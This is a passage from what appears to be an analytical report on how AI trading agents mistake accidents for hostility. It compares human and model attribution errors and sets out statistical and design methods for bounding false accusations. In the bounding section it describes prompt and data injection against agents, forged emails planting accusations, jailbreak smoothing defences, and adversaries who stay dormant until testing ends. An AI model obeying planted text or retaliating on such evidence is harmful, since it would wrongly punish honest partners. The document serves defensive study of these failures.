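*Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) measured this kind of error in people. Its 36 players saw their own payoffs but not their partners' moves. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player 13. The computer then changed each payoff by a random amount of up to 24 points.

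A player who cooperated and received 50 points knew that the partner had cooperated too, because a cooperator whose partner hadn't cooperated could get at most 37. A player who cooperated and received 30 couldn't tell, since that could be 48 minus 18 if the partner had cooperated or 13 plus 17 if the partner hadn't. Players also learned whether the partner's payoff was above or below a number they had chosen in advance, which was a weak clue. After each round, they estimated the chance that the partner had cooperated, and accurate estimates earned extra points.

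Players were wrong about their partners' moves in about 33% of the ambiguous rounds and 8% of the others, or 15–17% of all rounds. Evans and Sesmero don't report false alarms and misses separately, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Players cooperated in about 40% of rounds and believed their partners had cooperated in about 45%, so misses exceeded false alarms by about 5% of rounds. If errors totaled 16% of rounds, players mistook about 14% of cooperative moves for defections and missed about 17% of defections, which gives a d′ of about 2.

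Much of this error came from the game's ambiguity. In an ambiguous round, an observer who used the clues perfectly but started out assuming that cooperation and defection were equally likely would still be wrong 38% of the time. The players did a little better, presumably because they remembered their partners' earlier behavior. A language model in the same position would face the same limit. The 8% error rate is a better measure of human fallibility, because the payoff in those rounds showed whether the partner had cooperated. These avoidable mistakes made up more than a third of the total.

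A second group of 44 played without random changes and cooperated in 68% of rounds, much more often than the first group. The two groups also settled on different strategies, according to estimates for the last three of their ten games.

| Strategy | With random changes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 38% | 4% |
| GRIM (never forgive a defection) | 25% | 25% |
| Tit-for-tat | 15% | 54% |

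Evans and Sesmero conclude that uncertainty made people less forgiving. GRIM became more common as the uncertain games went on, but by the end it was equally common in both groups. The main difference was that constant defection had replaced tit-for-tat.

The players' reactions suggest the same thing. After inferring a defection, they defected about 85% of the time with random changes and 86% without. After inferring cooperation, they cooperated 64% of the time with random changes and 91% without. So uncertainty made people less willing to return cooperation, perhaps because they expected to get away with defecting or feared that their partners would. It didn't make them retaliate more readily against a perceived defection.

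### Patience with known accidents

People were more patient when they could see the other player's move and only had to guess whether it was intended. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In most of the games, the computer reversed one move in eight, and the players knew this rate.

In games with errors where cooperation could be worthwhile, players cooperated 63% to 77% of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in comparable games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before punishing their partner. They also tried cooperating again somewhat more often after cooperation had broken down, in 18% to 33% of rounds compared with 6% to 28% without errors.

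This patience required players to remember more. About 65% of them used strategies that depended on more than the previous round, compared with 28% in games without errors. Rand and colleagues later found that players used simpler strategies when they could see their partners' intentions. They suggest that players who couldn't see those intentions had been using earlier rounds to infer them.

A low error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight. The main findings also appear reliable. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records a successful replication in 2016.

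The contrast between Fudenberg and colleagues' players and Evans and Sesmero's fits the theory that perception errors are harder to repair than execution errors. Fudenberg and colleagues' players always agreed about which moves had been made, while Evans and Sesmero's players each had a private guess. But the payoffs also differed, and private information doesn't always reduce cooperation. Evans and Sesmero cite an experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette in which players received private signals of known accuracy and did not cooperate significantly less than when players saw every move. Knowing how often a signal is wrong may therefore help people tolerate its errors.

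### People who act for a group

Alder's agent acts for a firm, so it should be compared with a clerk who does the same. People seem to cope worse with accidents when they represent others. In *Coping with Noise in Social Dilemmas*, 294 Dutch students played 35 rounds of a game in which each side could give the other coins worth twice as much to the recipient. Some played for themselves, while others believed they represented a team from their university. The partner was really a program that copied the student's previous gift.

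In half of the games, the computer removed three coins from a gift every fourth round, alternating between the two sides. The recipient didn't know whether a small gift was deliberate. These accidents significantly reduced cooperation among the representatives but not among the individuals. Over the whole game, the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). It was clearer in the rounds just after an accident had reduced the partner's gift (p = 0.017).

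Representatives also thought their partners less well-meaning than people playing for themselves did, even though the program played the same way against everyone. Players who thought better of their partner cooperated more when accidents could happen, but not significantly more when accidents were impossible. Studies of volunteers who play for themselves may therefore overestimate how trusting human negotiators are.

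### Hostile attribution bias

Some people are much quicker than others to see hostile intent in other people's behaviour, a tendency psychologists call *hostile attribution bias*. In an example from *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025), one driver who is cut off by another car dismisses it as carelessness, while another takes it as an attack and responds by tailgating.

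The questionnaire in their title has 15 short stories about unpleasant events, five of them deliberate, five accidental and five ambiguous. In one, a group of teenagers laughs as the reader walks past. Readers rate how deliberate the act was, how angry they feel and how much they blame the other person. They also describe in their own words why the person did it and how they would respond. The questionnaire therefore has separate measures of how much hostility readers infer and how they respond to it.

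The bias only weakly predicts aggression. In 2002, Orobio de Castro and colleagues combined 41 studies of children, with about 6,000 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.17 between seeing hostile intent and behaving aggressively. That correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation in aggression.

Scores on the questionnaire aren't false alarm rates, because the ambiguous stories have no right answer. Clear errors are possible only in the stories about accidents, where seeing hostility is a false alarm, and those about deliberate acts, where failing to see it is a miss. Lyu and colleagues used language models to grade people's answers and didn't test how the models themselves would interpret the stories. The stories would be a good test of that, although a model may have seen published versions of them in training.

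### False alarms in the military record

Some of the best-known human decisions about apparent attacks involved faulty machines.

| Date | Apparent attack | Actual cause | Who caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | American screens showed a large Soviet missile attack | data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system | officers who checked the satellites and radars |
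| June 1980 | American screens showed changing numbers of incoming missiles | a computer chip had failed | officers who noticed the erratic numbers and checked the sensors |
| September 1983 | a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles | sunlight had reflected off clouds | Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty |
| July 1988 | the crew of the USS Vincennes thought a fighter was diving towards the ship | the crew had misidentified an Iranian airliner | nobody, and 290 people died |
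| January 2020 | an Iranian missile crew took Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 for a threat | the crew had misaligned its radar, according to Iran | nobody, and 176 people died |

People prevented disaster in the three nuclear cases partly because they could check the warnings or judge whether they made sense. The American officers could check sensors that did not depend on the faulty part of the system. Petrov had no such confirmation in time. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm.

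Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computer correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack. The Iranian missile crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was also expecting an attack, because Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier. Iranian investigators said the operator could not reach his commanders and fired without permission, but Canada criticised their account as incomplete.

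Like the Patriot incidents, these cases can't provide a purely human error rate, but they show that a human check is most useful when the person has other evidence and time to consult it. A clerk who sees only the faulty delivery log may do no better than Alder's agent.

### People and models on the same questions

In the closest direct comparison, language models were less suspicious than people. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who knows of fraudulent billing and, depending on the version, stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Dreher compared their ratings with those of two earlier groups of 125 and 742 people.

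On average, the models rated hostile motives 1.07 points lower than people did and the desire to help others 1.13 points higher. In one of the two comparisons, people rated the doctor's motives 0.66 points more hostile when the doctor reported the fraud than when the doctor stayed silent. The change in the models' ratings ranged from a fall of 0.38 points to a rise of 0.49. Suspicion also affected most models' overall judgment of the doctor's character less than it affected people's.

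The fictional doctor has no true motive, so the models were not necessarily more accurate than people. Their low ratings could mean that they are better at recognising good intentions, or just that they tend not to call anyone hostile. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind today's best.

The doctor hadn't harmed the models, either. In Anthropic's shared-server experiment, every model suspected the other agents once it found that its own work had been undone. So a model may judge a stranger in a story kindly and still suspect a partner that seems to have harmed it.

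*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) also found that models were more lenient than people towards patients. It gave models healthcare scenarios from an earlier human study. The models agreed with people about whether patients were responsible for their own harmful behaviour, but were much less willing to say the patients were at fault.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 7,639 questions about whether a person deserved no, low, medium or high responsibility or blame. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the answers of two psychologists 58% of the time. The psychologists agreed with each other on 86.8% of the original questions. The models had an easier set, because the researchers removed the questions on which the psychologists disagreed. But the score counts "medium" instead of "high" as completely wrong, and it doesn't show whether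 models blamed people too much or too little.

A model can also correctly identify an act as deliberate and still assign blame differently from people. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five smaller models. For three of the five, the classifiers were nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether the character had acted deliberately.

War games compare what people and models do, not what they believe. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Three models, all now old, simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 did so for 10, and GPT-4o for 9. During the game, an American AI weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. But the players were on the American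 side and knew about the malfunction, so the game didn't test whether they would have mistaken a Chinese accident for an attack.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of business students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so the second-round figures are about what random choice would produce. The comparison doesn't include how often different student groups agreed on the same decision, so some of the difference between models and students may be ordinary human disagreement.

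Models may also be slower than people to correct a mistaken view of a partner. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the partner switched from one fixed strategy to another midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models noticed the change but adapted more slowly than people did. If Alder's agent were similarly slow, it might keep punishing Birch after deliveries had returned to normal.

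None of these studies compares how often people and models mistake the same harmless acts for hostile ones, and we found no other study that does. Payne's simulated nuclear crises included accidents that the opponent couldn't distinguish from deliberate acts, but had no human players. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether people or current models have the lower false alarm rate.

### Ten interactions a day and ten thousand

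An agent with a much lower error rate than a human can still raise more false alarms if it handles many more interactions. If a clerk handles 10 interactions a day and wrongly suspects the other party in 2% of them, the clerk raises one false alarm every five days. An agent that handles 10,000 a day with a 0.1% error rate raises ten false alarms a day, which is 50 times as many as the clerk despite an error rate 20 times lower. To raise as few as the clerk, the agent would need an error rate of 1 in 50,000.

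The relevant comparison depends on what the agent replaces. If all 10,000 interactions would have happened anyway, Alder would have needed 1,000 clerks, who would have raised 200 false alarms a day, so the agent would be a large improvement. But cheap automation may also lead Alder to split one weekly order into thousands of small purchases. In that case, most of the agent's false alarms would come from interactions that would not have happened without it.

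Birch would care more about how often Alder wrongly accuses it. If Alder divides its 10,000 daily interactions equally among 1,000 suppliers, it would wrongly accuse each one about once every 100 days.

### Different people and identical copies

Two groups with the same average error rate can differ in how the errors are spread among their members. Suppose a company employs 100 clerks, of whom 90 suspect honest suppliers 1% of the time and ten do so 11% of the time. The average is 2%. The company could halve it by retraining the ten, and an honest supplier whom one of them accused could ask for a second opinion from another clerk, who would probably disagree. If 100 copies of a model had the same 2% rate, there would be no small group to retrain, and a second copy would often repeat the first one's mistake.

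Real people vary a great deal. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, no single strategy accounted for more than 30% of players in any version of the game. Giving a model different personalities may not reproduce this variety. Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths and found no significant difference in their models' decisions. Wu and Dreher gave their models simulated ages and occupations, and these had little effect on the ratings.

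People can also explain what they meant, although they don't always tell the truth. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which players sometimes made a move by accident and could tell each other which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the rewards for cooperating were high and reduced it when they were lower.

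Alder can also question an agent, far more thoroughly than it could a clerk. It can show fresh copies of the agent the same delivery record a thousand times, changing one detail at a time to see which detail triggers the accusation, whereas a clerk would remember the first attempt. The agent's own explanation is less useful because, as Wu and Dreher point out, the reasons a model gives don't necessarily reflect what produced its answer.

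## Ways to bound the error and its cost

Alder can run its agent on thousands of old delivery records and count the mistakes before letting it seize anyone's deposit. This may give Alder a *bound*, an upper limit on an error rate or its cost that holds under stated assumptions. Other methods limit the effect of an attack, the share of honest partners the agent accuses, or the damage an accusation can do. No single method covers all four sources of error, because they break different assumptions.

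### Testing

Suppose the agent reads n records of honest deliveries and accuses nobody. If its false alarm rate were a, the probability of this would be (1 − a)^n, which falls to 5% when a is about 3/n. Alder can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a false alarm, and a single false alarm among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300. An agent that needs a rate of 1 in 20,000 to get safely through a thousand trades would have to complete 60,000 trials without a false alarm.

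Short tests show very little about rare errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes tests of a software tool made to fail at random, at rates as low as 1 in 10,000. At the three lowest rates, no failures occurred in any of the 90 runs of 50 trials. Someone who saw one of those runs could conclude only that the tool failed less than 6% of the time, when the true rate was 0.1% or lower. Pooling the runs wouldn't have helped much, because all the runs at a given rate used the same random seed.

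Alder's records may overlap in a similar way. If 30,000 records come from 30 suppliers, and the agent's errors on records from the same supplier have a correlation of just 0.01, the records provide only about as much information as 2,700 independent ones. The bound is then roughly 1 in 900.

Some tests provide much more evidence per trial than others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 clean trials barely distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, since the clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. But if bad systems fail a test 90% of the time and good ones fail it 10% of the time, passing it once is as much evidence as about 4,400 of those clean trials. Alder should therefore include late ships and split orders in its tests. These hard cases can expose a bad agent quickly, although they don't measure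 its false alarm rate in ordinary trade.

The 3/n rule also assumes that Alder chose n in advance. In practice, developers tend to test, fix what they find and stop when they feel satisfied. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid whenever the developers stop testing.

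The method works like a series of bets. In every session, a gambler bets that no new kind of failure will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were u. A session without one multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + u, while a session with one leaves only a fraction u of it. If the chance were u or higher, the gambler would have at most a 5% probability of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount, so reaching it rules out a chance of u or higher with 95% confidence. For u = 0.1%, this takes about 3,000 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method spreads the money over many stakes and starting times, because the chance falls as testers find more failures.

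All these bounds assume that the test resembles real use. In the earlier example, a change in the share of deliveries by sea raised an agent's false alarm rate from 1.1% to about 30%, and testing more road deliveries would not have revealed this. Similarly, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that certificates for multi-step tasks depend on assumptions that audits don't test. Attackers are a harder problem because, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, no finite test can rule out one who stays inactive until testing ends. Continued monitoring with the power to withdraw the agent limits the damage, but less work gets completed.

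Testing catches hallucinations and misparsed records if Alder tests the agent with the software it will use in practice. The resulting bound on error applies to each copy of the agent, but it doesn't limit the chance that every copy will accuse Birch on the same day.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces a sample of attacks with a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a model's output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such a proof for any classifier by adding random noise to the input many times and returning the most common answer:

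g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c)

Here f is the original classifier, g is the smoothed one, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each number in the input. Suppose f gives its most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same answer after any change δ whose length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

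With only two possible answers, the radius R is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the observed probabilities. That classifier's answer can change just beyond R, so the probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

The certificate doesn't cover Cedar's attack, which shifted each of 100 sensor readings by 0.1, a change of length 1. With σ = 0.5, the classifier still calls the honest delivery honest for about 91% of the random noise samples, so R = 0.5 × 1.33 = 0.67. That covers shifts of up to 0.067 in every reading. Smoothing also doesn't make this classifier safer, because the classifier is linear, and Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's answers. Alder only learns from the certificate how large an attack the classifier could already withstand.

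Smoothing can make more complicated classifiers safer, but it also makes them less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was provably right on 49% of images for any change of length up to 0.5. A change of length 1 could take one pixel value from black to white, or alter 1,000 values by about 3% each. With enough noise to certify changes up to length 3, the classifier was provably right on 12% of images, and its accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 44%. Certification also takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which studies how to use fewer.

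This guarantee doesn't cover planted text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that language models read items from a fixed vocabulary, so Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for them. Also, adding a sentence that accuses Birch of theft isn't a small change to a delivery note.

SmoothLLM adapts the idea to text to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce harmful output. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that an attack fails once at least k of its characters have changed. If the attack fails on each altered copy with probability 0.8, it fails on a majority of 11 copies 98.8% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces that assumption with a probabilistic one. Either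 version may suit a string of gibberish that works only when every character is right, but an accusation such as "Birch resold the castings" can still be understood with several typos in it.

Other defences restrict what the agent can do after reading planted text. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, describes one called CaMeL, which stops instructions hidden in shared documents from hijacking an agent's actions. *APEX* (2026) presents a system that fixes what a task authorises before the agent reads anything untrusted. The system then checks whether the task authorises each action and endorses the information behind it. Attacks never succeeded on five of six benchmarks and succeeded 0.56% of the time on the sixth. These are test results rather than proofs, so future attacks may succeed more often.

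A planted false fact is harder to block than a planted order. *SPA* (2026) notes that a planted value, such as a bank account number, can mislead an agent that follows its user's plan exactly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that planted orders succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against leading defences, while planted data disguised as trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time. If Alder accepted only the dock's own log as grounds for seizing a deposit, Cedar's forged email could not trigger a seizure, but a mistake in the log still could.

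### Conformal prediction and abstention

Alder's agent can abstain and ask someone instead of labeling every missing delivery honest or hostile. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed starting in the 1990s, provides a way to decide when to abstain.

Alder collects n deliveries that it knows were honest and that the agent didn't see in training. The agent gives each a suspicion score, and Alder sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The agent may call a new delivery hostile only if its score is above the threshold.

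The guarantee requires the new honest delivery to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all orders of the n + 1 deliveries are equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. With 999 deliveries and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and only 10 of the 1,000 possible ranks lie above it. Alder could use known thefts to set a second threshold. The agent may call a delivery honest if its score is below that threshold, and would abstain if the score is between the two.

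Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, state the general version. For an input X with true answer Y, the method produces a set of answers C(X) such that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds for any model, however poor, but a poor model will leave more cases undecided. The general version isn't enough for Alder because thefts are rare. If suppliers steal 0.5% of deliveries, an agent that always answers "honest" is right 99.5% of the time and never catches a thief. Calibrating on honest deliveries alone controls the false alarm rate directly.

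For a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, Alder needs 9,999 honest deliveries and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. With fewer deliveries, the agent can't accuse anyone. This is a third of what the 3/n rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the sets of deliveries Alder might have collected. For any one set of 9,999, there is a 5% chance that the real rate is above 3 in 10,000. The guarantee also averages over suppliers, so those who ship by sea could receive nearly all the false alarms.

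*Conformal risk control* bounds an average loss instead of an error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with an adjustable level of caution. More caution must never increase the loss, and the loss must never exceed some maximum B. They choose the lowest level of caution for which

(n × average loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

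The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Suppose Alder wants wrongful retaliation to cost no more than £10 per honest delivery, when wrongly seizing a deposit costs £40,000 and wrongly holding back motors costs £2,000 a week. With 9,999 calibration deliveries, the total loss on them can be at most £60,000, which is the cost of one wrongful seizure plus ten weeks of wrongly withheld motors. The rule doesn't work if Alder also counts the cost of missed thefts, because more caution makes those more common. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to losses that can rise as well as fall with more caution.

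Researchers have used similar methods to make language models abstain. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives guarantees on how often a model answers and how often its answers are correct. Across six datasets, the model's answers were correct 75.0% of the time on average, below the 80% Alder needs before it seizes a deposit. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies conformal prediction to several models that debate a question, and the system acts only if a single answer remains in the set. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, more than one answer remained 81.9% of the time, so the system would have referred the question to a person.

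This safeguard can fail when the models influence one another. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them invented conversations in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. Among questions where the models had been only just confident enough, it fell from 87% to 47%. When the conversation turned a right answer into a wrong one, the largest model's set contained only the wrong answer 71% of the time, and a system using the rule would have acted on it. Alder would therefore have to calibrate its agent under the conditions in which it will work, including any messages from other agents.

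### Correcting for distribution shift

Conformal guarantees also fail when the new deliveries differ from the old ones. Tibshirani and colleagues showed this with measurements of noise from aircraft wings. A method designed to cover 90% of cases covered 90.2% when the new cases resembled the old ones, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix. They restored coverage to 90.8% by weighting each calibration case by how common its type was in the new mix compared with the old one.

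This correction reduces the effective sample size. Suppose that 1% of Alder's 10,000 calibration deliveries came by sea, but half of its future deliveries will. Each sea delivery must then count about 100 times as much as each road delivery. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a formula by which the 10,000 weighted records are equivalent to only about 400 equally weighted ones.

Alder also has to know the new mix, or estimate it from plenty of recent deliveries. The relationship between a record and the truth must stay the same, and the calibration data must be able to contain the new cases, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states. If no delivery has ever come by sea, Alder has no sea records to reweight. The weights wouldn't help in Hu and Su's experiment either, because the questions stayed the same and only the models' scores changed.

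For other shifts, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage using the total variation distance between the old and new data. That bound is often hard to use because estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes.

### Independent evidence

A second source of evidence can help with all four kinds of error if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the earlier example, a second independent alarm raised the probability of theft from 32% to 98%, because each alarm multiplied the odds of theft by 95.

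A second alarm is much weaker evidence when the observers share errors. If they share their verdict 10% of the time (r = 0.1 in the earlier model), the second alarm multiplies the odds by only about 8.8, which is why the probability reached only 81%. At r = 0.5, it less than doubles the odds. A more accurate observer of the same kind wouldn't help much. At r = 0.1, halving the second observer's separate errors would raise the multiplier only from 8.8 to about 9.4, so Alder would do better to use a different kind of observer.

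A model from another family is one option, but it can't correct a false log that both models read. Hu and Su combined four models from different developers, and under pressure the combination did worse than three of the four did alone, because all four had read the same invented conversation. A weighbridge, a tracker on the truck or a person in the warehouse would provide evidence that doesn't pass through the scanner.

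Checking for a receipt can either clear a partner or incriminate it. Suppose Alder's dock staff sign a receipt for 98% of honest deliveries, and thieves get a receipt 1% of the time. After a single alarm, the probability of theft is 32%. Finding a receipt lowers it to 0.5%, and finding none raises it to 96%. These figures assume that whatever stopped the scanner didn't also stop the staff from signing.

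A digital signature lets software check who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since. Cedar couldn't forge a signed message from Birch without Birch's secret key. If every log entry also contains a short code computed from the previous entry, a deleted entry leaves a visible break. Ordinary software should check the signature before the agent reads the record, because a model may accept text that only looks official. A signed record can still be false, for example if it comes from a faulty scanner.

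Receipts signed by both firms can also help settle who broke the agreement. Contrite tit-for-tat failed after the faulty scan because Alder and Birch disagreed about this. If each holds the same receipt, they can agree that the delivery took place, and Alder can accept that its reprisal was a mistake.

Agents don't always consult the evidence they have. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a model that met the same fault twice. It correctly checked the state of the system before trying again the first time, but didn't check the second time. Alder could have the software block any reprisal until the agent has looked for a receipt, rather than rely on the agent to check.

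### Limits on the response

Limiting what an agent may do caps the cost of its errors but doesn't make them less frequent. Suppose Alder's software lets the agent hold back one week's motors from at most three suppliers a month, and nothing more. If each wrongful reprisal costs £2,000, wrongful reprisals can cost at most £6,000 a month, even if Cedar controls everything the agent reads. This holds only if the agent can't change the limit.

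The cap protects Alder better than it protects Birch. If 1,000 customers use copies of the same agent, all 1,000 could hold back their goods in the same week without any exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, someone would have to limit the total, for example by making an industry fraud register wait a week for the supplier's reply before it publishes an accusation.

The easiest way to limit the error is to ask Birch about its actions before responding to them. If Birch is honest, it can send its receipt or the truck's location, which a thief would have to forge. A promise alone is weaker evidence, because a thief would make the same one.

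Waiting can be as useful as a second observer. Suppose half of the remaining false alarms clear up each day as late trucks arrive. After a week, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to less than 0.01%, and an alarm that is still active has a 98% chance of being right. But waiting won't clear a false alarm caused by a missing log entry, so someone also has to look in the warehouse.

Alder can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. A 32% chance of theft justified holding back the motors but not seizing the deposit. Reporting Birch to the whole industry might cost £1 million if the report were wrong, so by the same rule Alder would need to be 99% sure. Even two independent alarms wouldn't be enough. Alder could instead freeze the deposit while it investigates. If Birch is innocent, it loses only the use of the money for a few days.

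Human review helps only if the reviewer is accurate enough. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) accounts for the cost of review and the expert's error rate when deciding which cases to refer. Suppose Alder must choose between seizing the deposit and doing nothing after a 32% alarm. Doing nothing carries a 32% chance of losing £10,000, an expected loss of £3,200. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time reduces the expected loss to £1,520, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than £1,680. If the reviewer is wrong more than about 10.5% of the time, even a free review increases the expected loss. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may well be that unreliable.

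Forgiveness, as in generous tit-for-tat, limits how long a mistake lasts. Developers may also be able to train agents to recover faster. In the tests on robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids, Li and colleagues changed only the training settings and improved the ability of teams of learning agents to recover from disturbances by an average of 60%. Those teams had no opponents to forgive, so the result may not apply to trade.

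### Whether restraint invites theft

A partner who knows these limits can exploit them. If Alder always waits a week and its strongest response is to hold back £2,000 worth of motors, a supplier can steal £10,000 worth of goods and gain more than it loses. Thieves may even learn from an announced limit how much they can safely take.

To see how far this objection goes, let G be the gain from a theft and L the penalty. Let D be the chance that Alder punishes a thief, and a the chance that it punishes an honest supplier. Stealing increases the expected penalty by (D − a)L, so it doesn't pay if

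(D − a) × L > G.

With D = 95%, a = 1% and G = £10,000, the penalty must be more than about £10,640. A penalty of £2,000 is far too small, so the objection is right about a response that never gets stronger. Forgiving too readily has a similar effect, because it lowers D.

Delay doesn't have to weaken deterrence. If waiting a week reduces false alarms without letting thieves escape, D stays the same and a falls, so the necessary penalty drops slightly, to about £10,530. An agent that punishes honest suppliers nearly as often as thieves gives suppliers little reason to stay honest. A thief might disappear during the week, but the agent can still collect the penalty if it immediately freezes a large enough deposit.

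The response can also become harsher after each confirmed theft. Alder's agent would have to remember earlier thefts for a long time, or a supplier could steal, behave well until the agent forgot, and steal again. Alder could also limit how much a supplier could steal by ordering smaller shipments or paying on delivery. If each shipment were worth £1,000, a £2,000 penalty would be enough.

Restraint is harder to justify when the first attack could destroy the victim's ability to respond, or when the other party has no deposit and will never trade again. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to address the first danger. Protection against attack makes restraint safer, because a victim that can survive the first blow has time to check whether the attack is real. A supplier that will never return has no future trade to lose, so Alder can only protect itself in advance.

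Developers can test how easily others can exploit an agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests measuring whether an agent protects itself or penalizes those who exploit it, and notes that the result may depend heavily on what the agent assumes about strangers. Developers should also test for false alarms, but not rely on that test alone, since an agent that never accuses anyone would pass it while remaining easy to exploit.

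The table shows how far each method covers the four sources of error.

| Method | Adversarial inputs | Hallucinated or misparsed observations | Distribution shift | Correlated errors among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | no bound if attackers wait or adapt | bounds the rate if the test uses the same software | no bound unless the test matches the new conditions | bounds each copy's rate, not joint errors |
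| Randomized smoothing | covers small numerical changes, not planted text | doesn't correct a consistent misreading | covers only changes within the radius | no protection |
| Conformal methods | no guarantee if an attacker chooses the cases or sways the scores | bound the average rate | weights help if the shift is known and the data includes such cases | bound each copy's rate, not joint errors |
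| Independent evidence | helps unless the attacker controls both sources | helps if the second source bypasses the misread record | helps if the second source still works in the new conditions | helps if the source is different, but another copy adds little |
| Limits on the response | cap the cost if the agent can't change them | cap the cost | cap the cost | cap each customer's response, not the total harm to one supplier |
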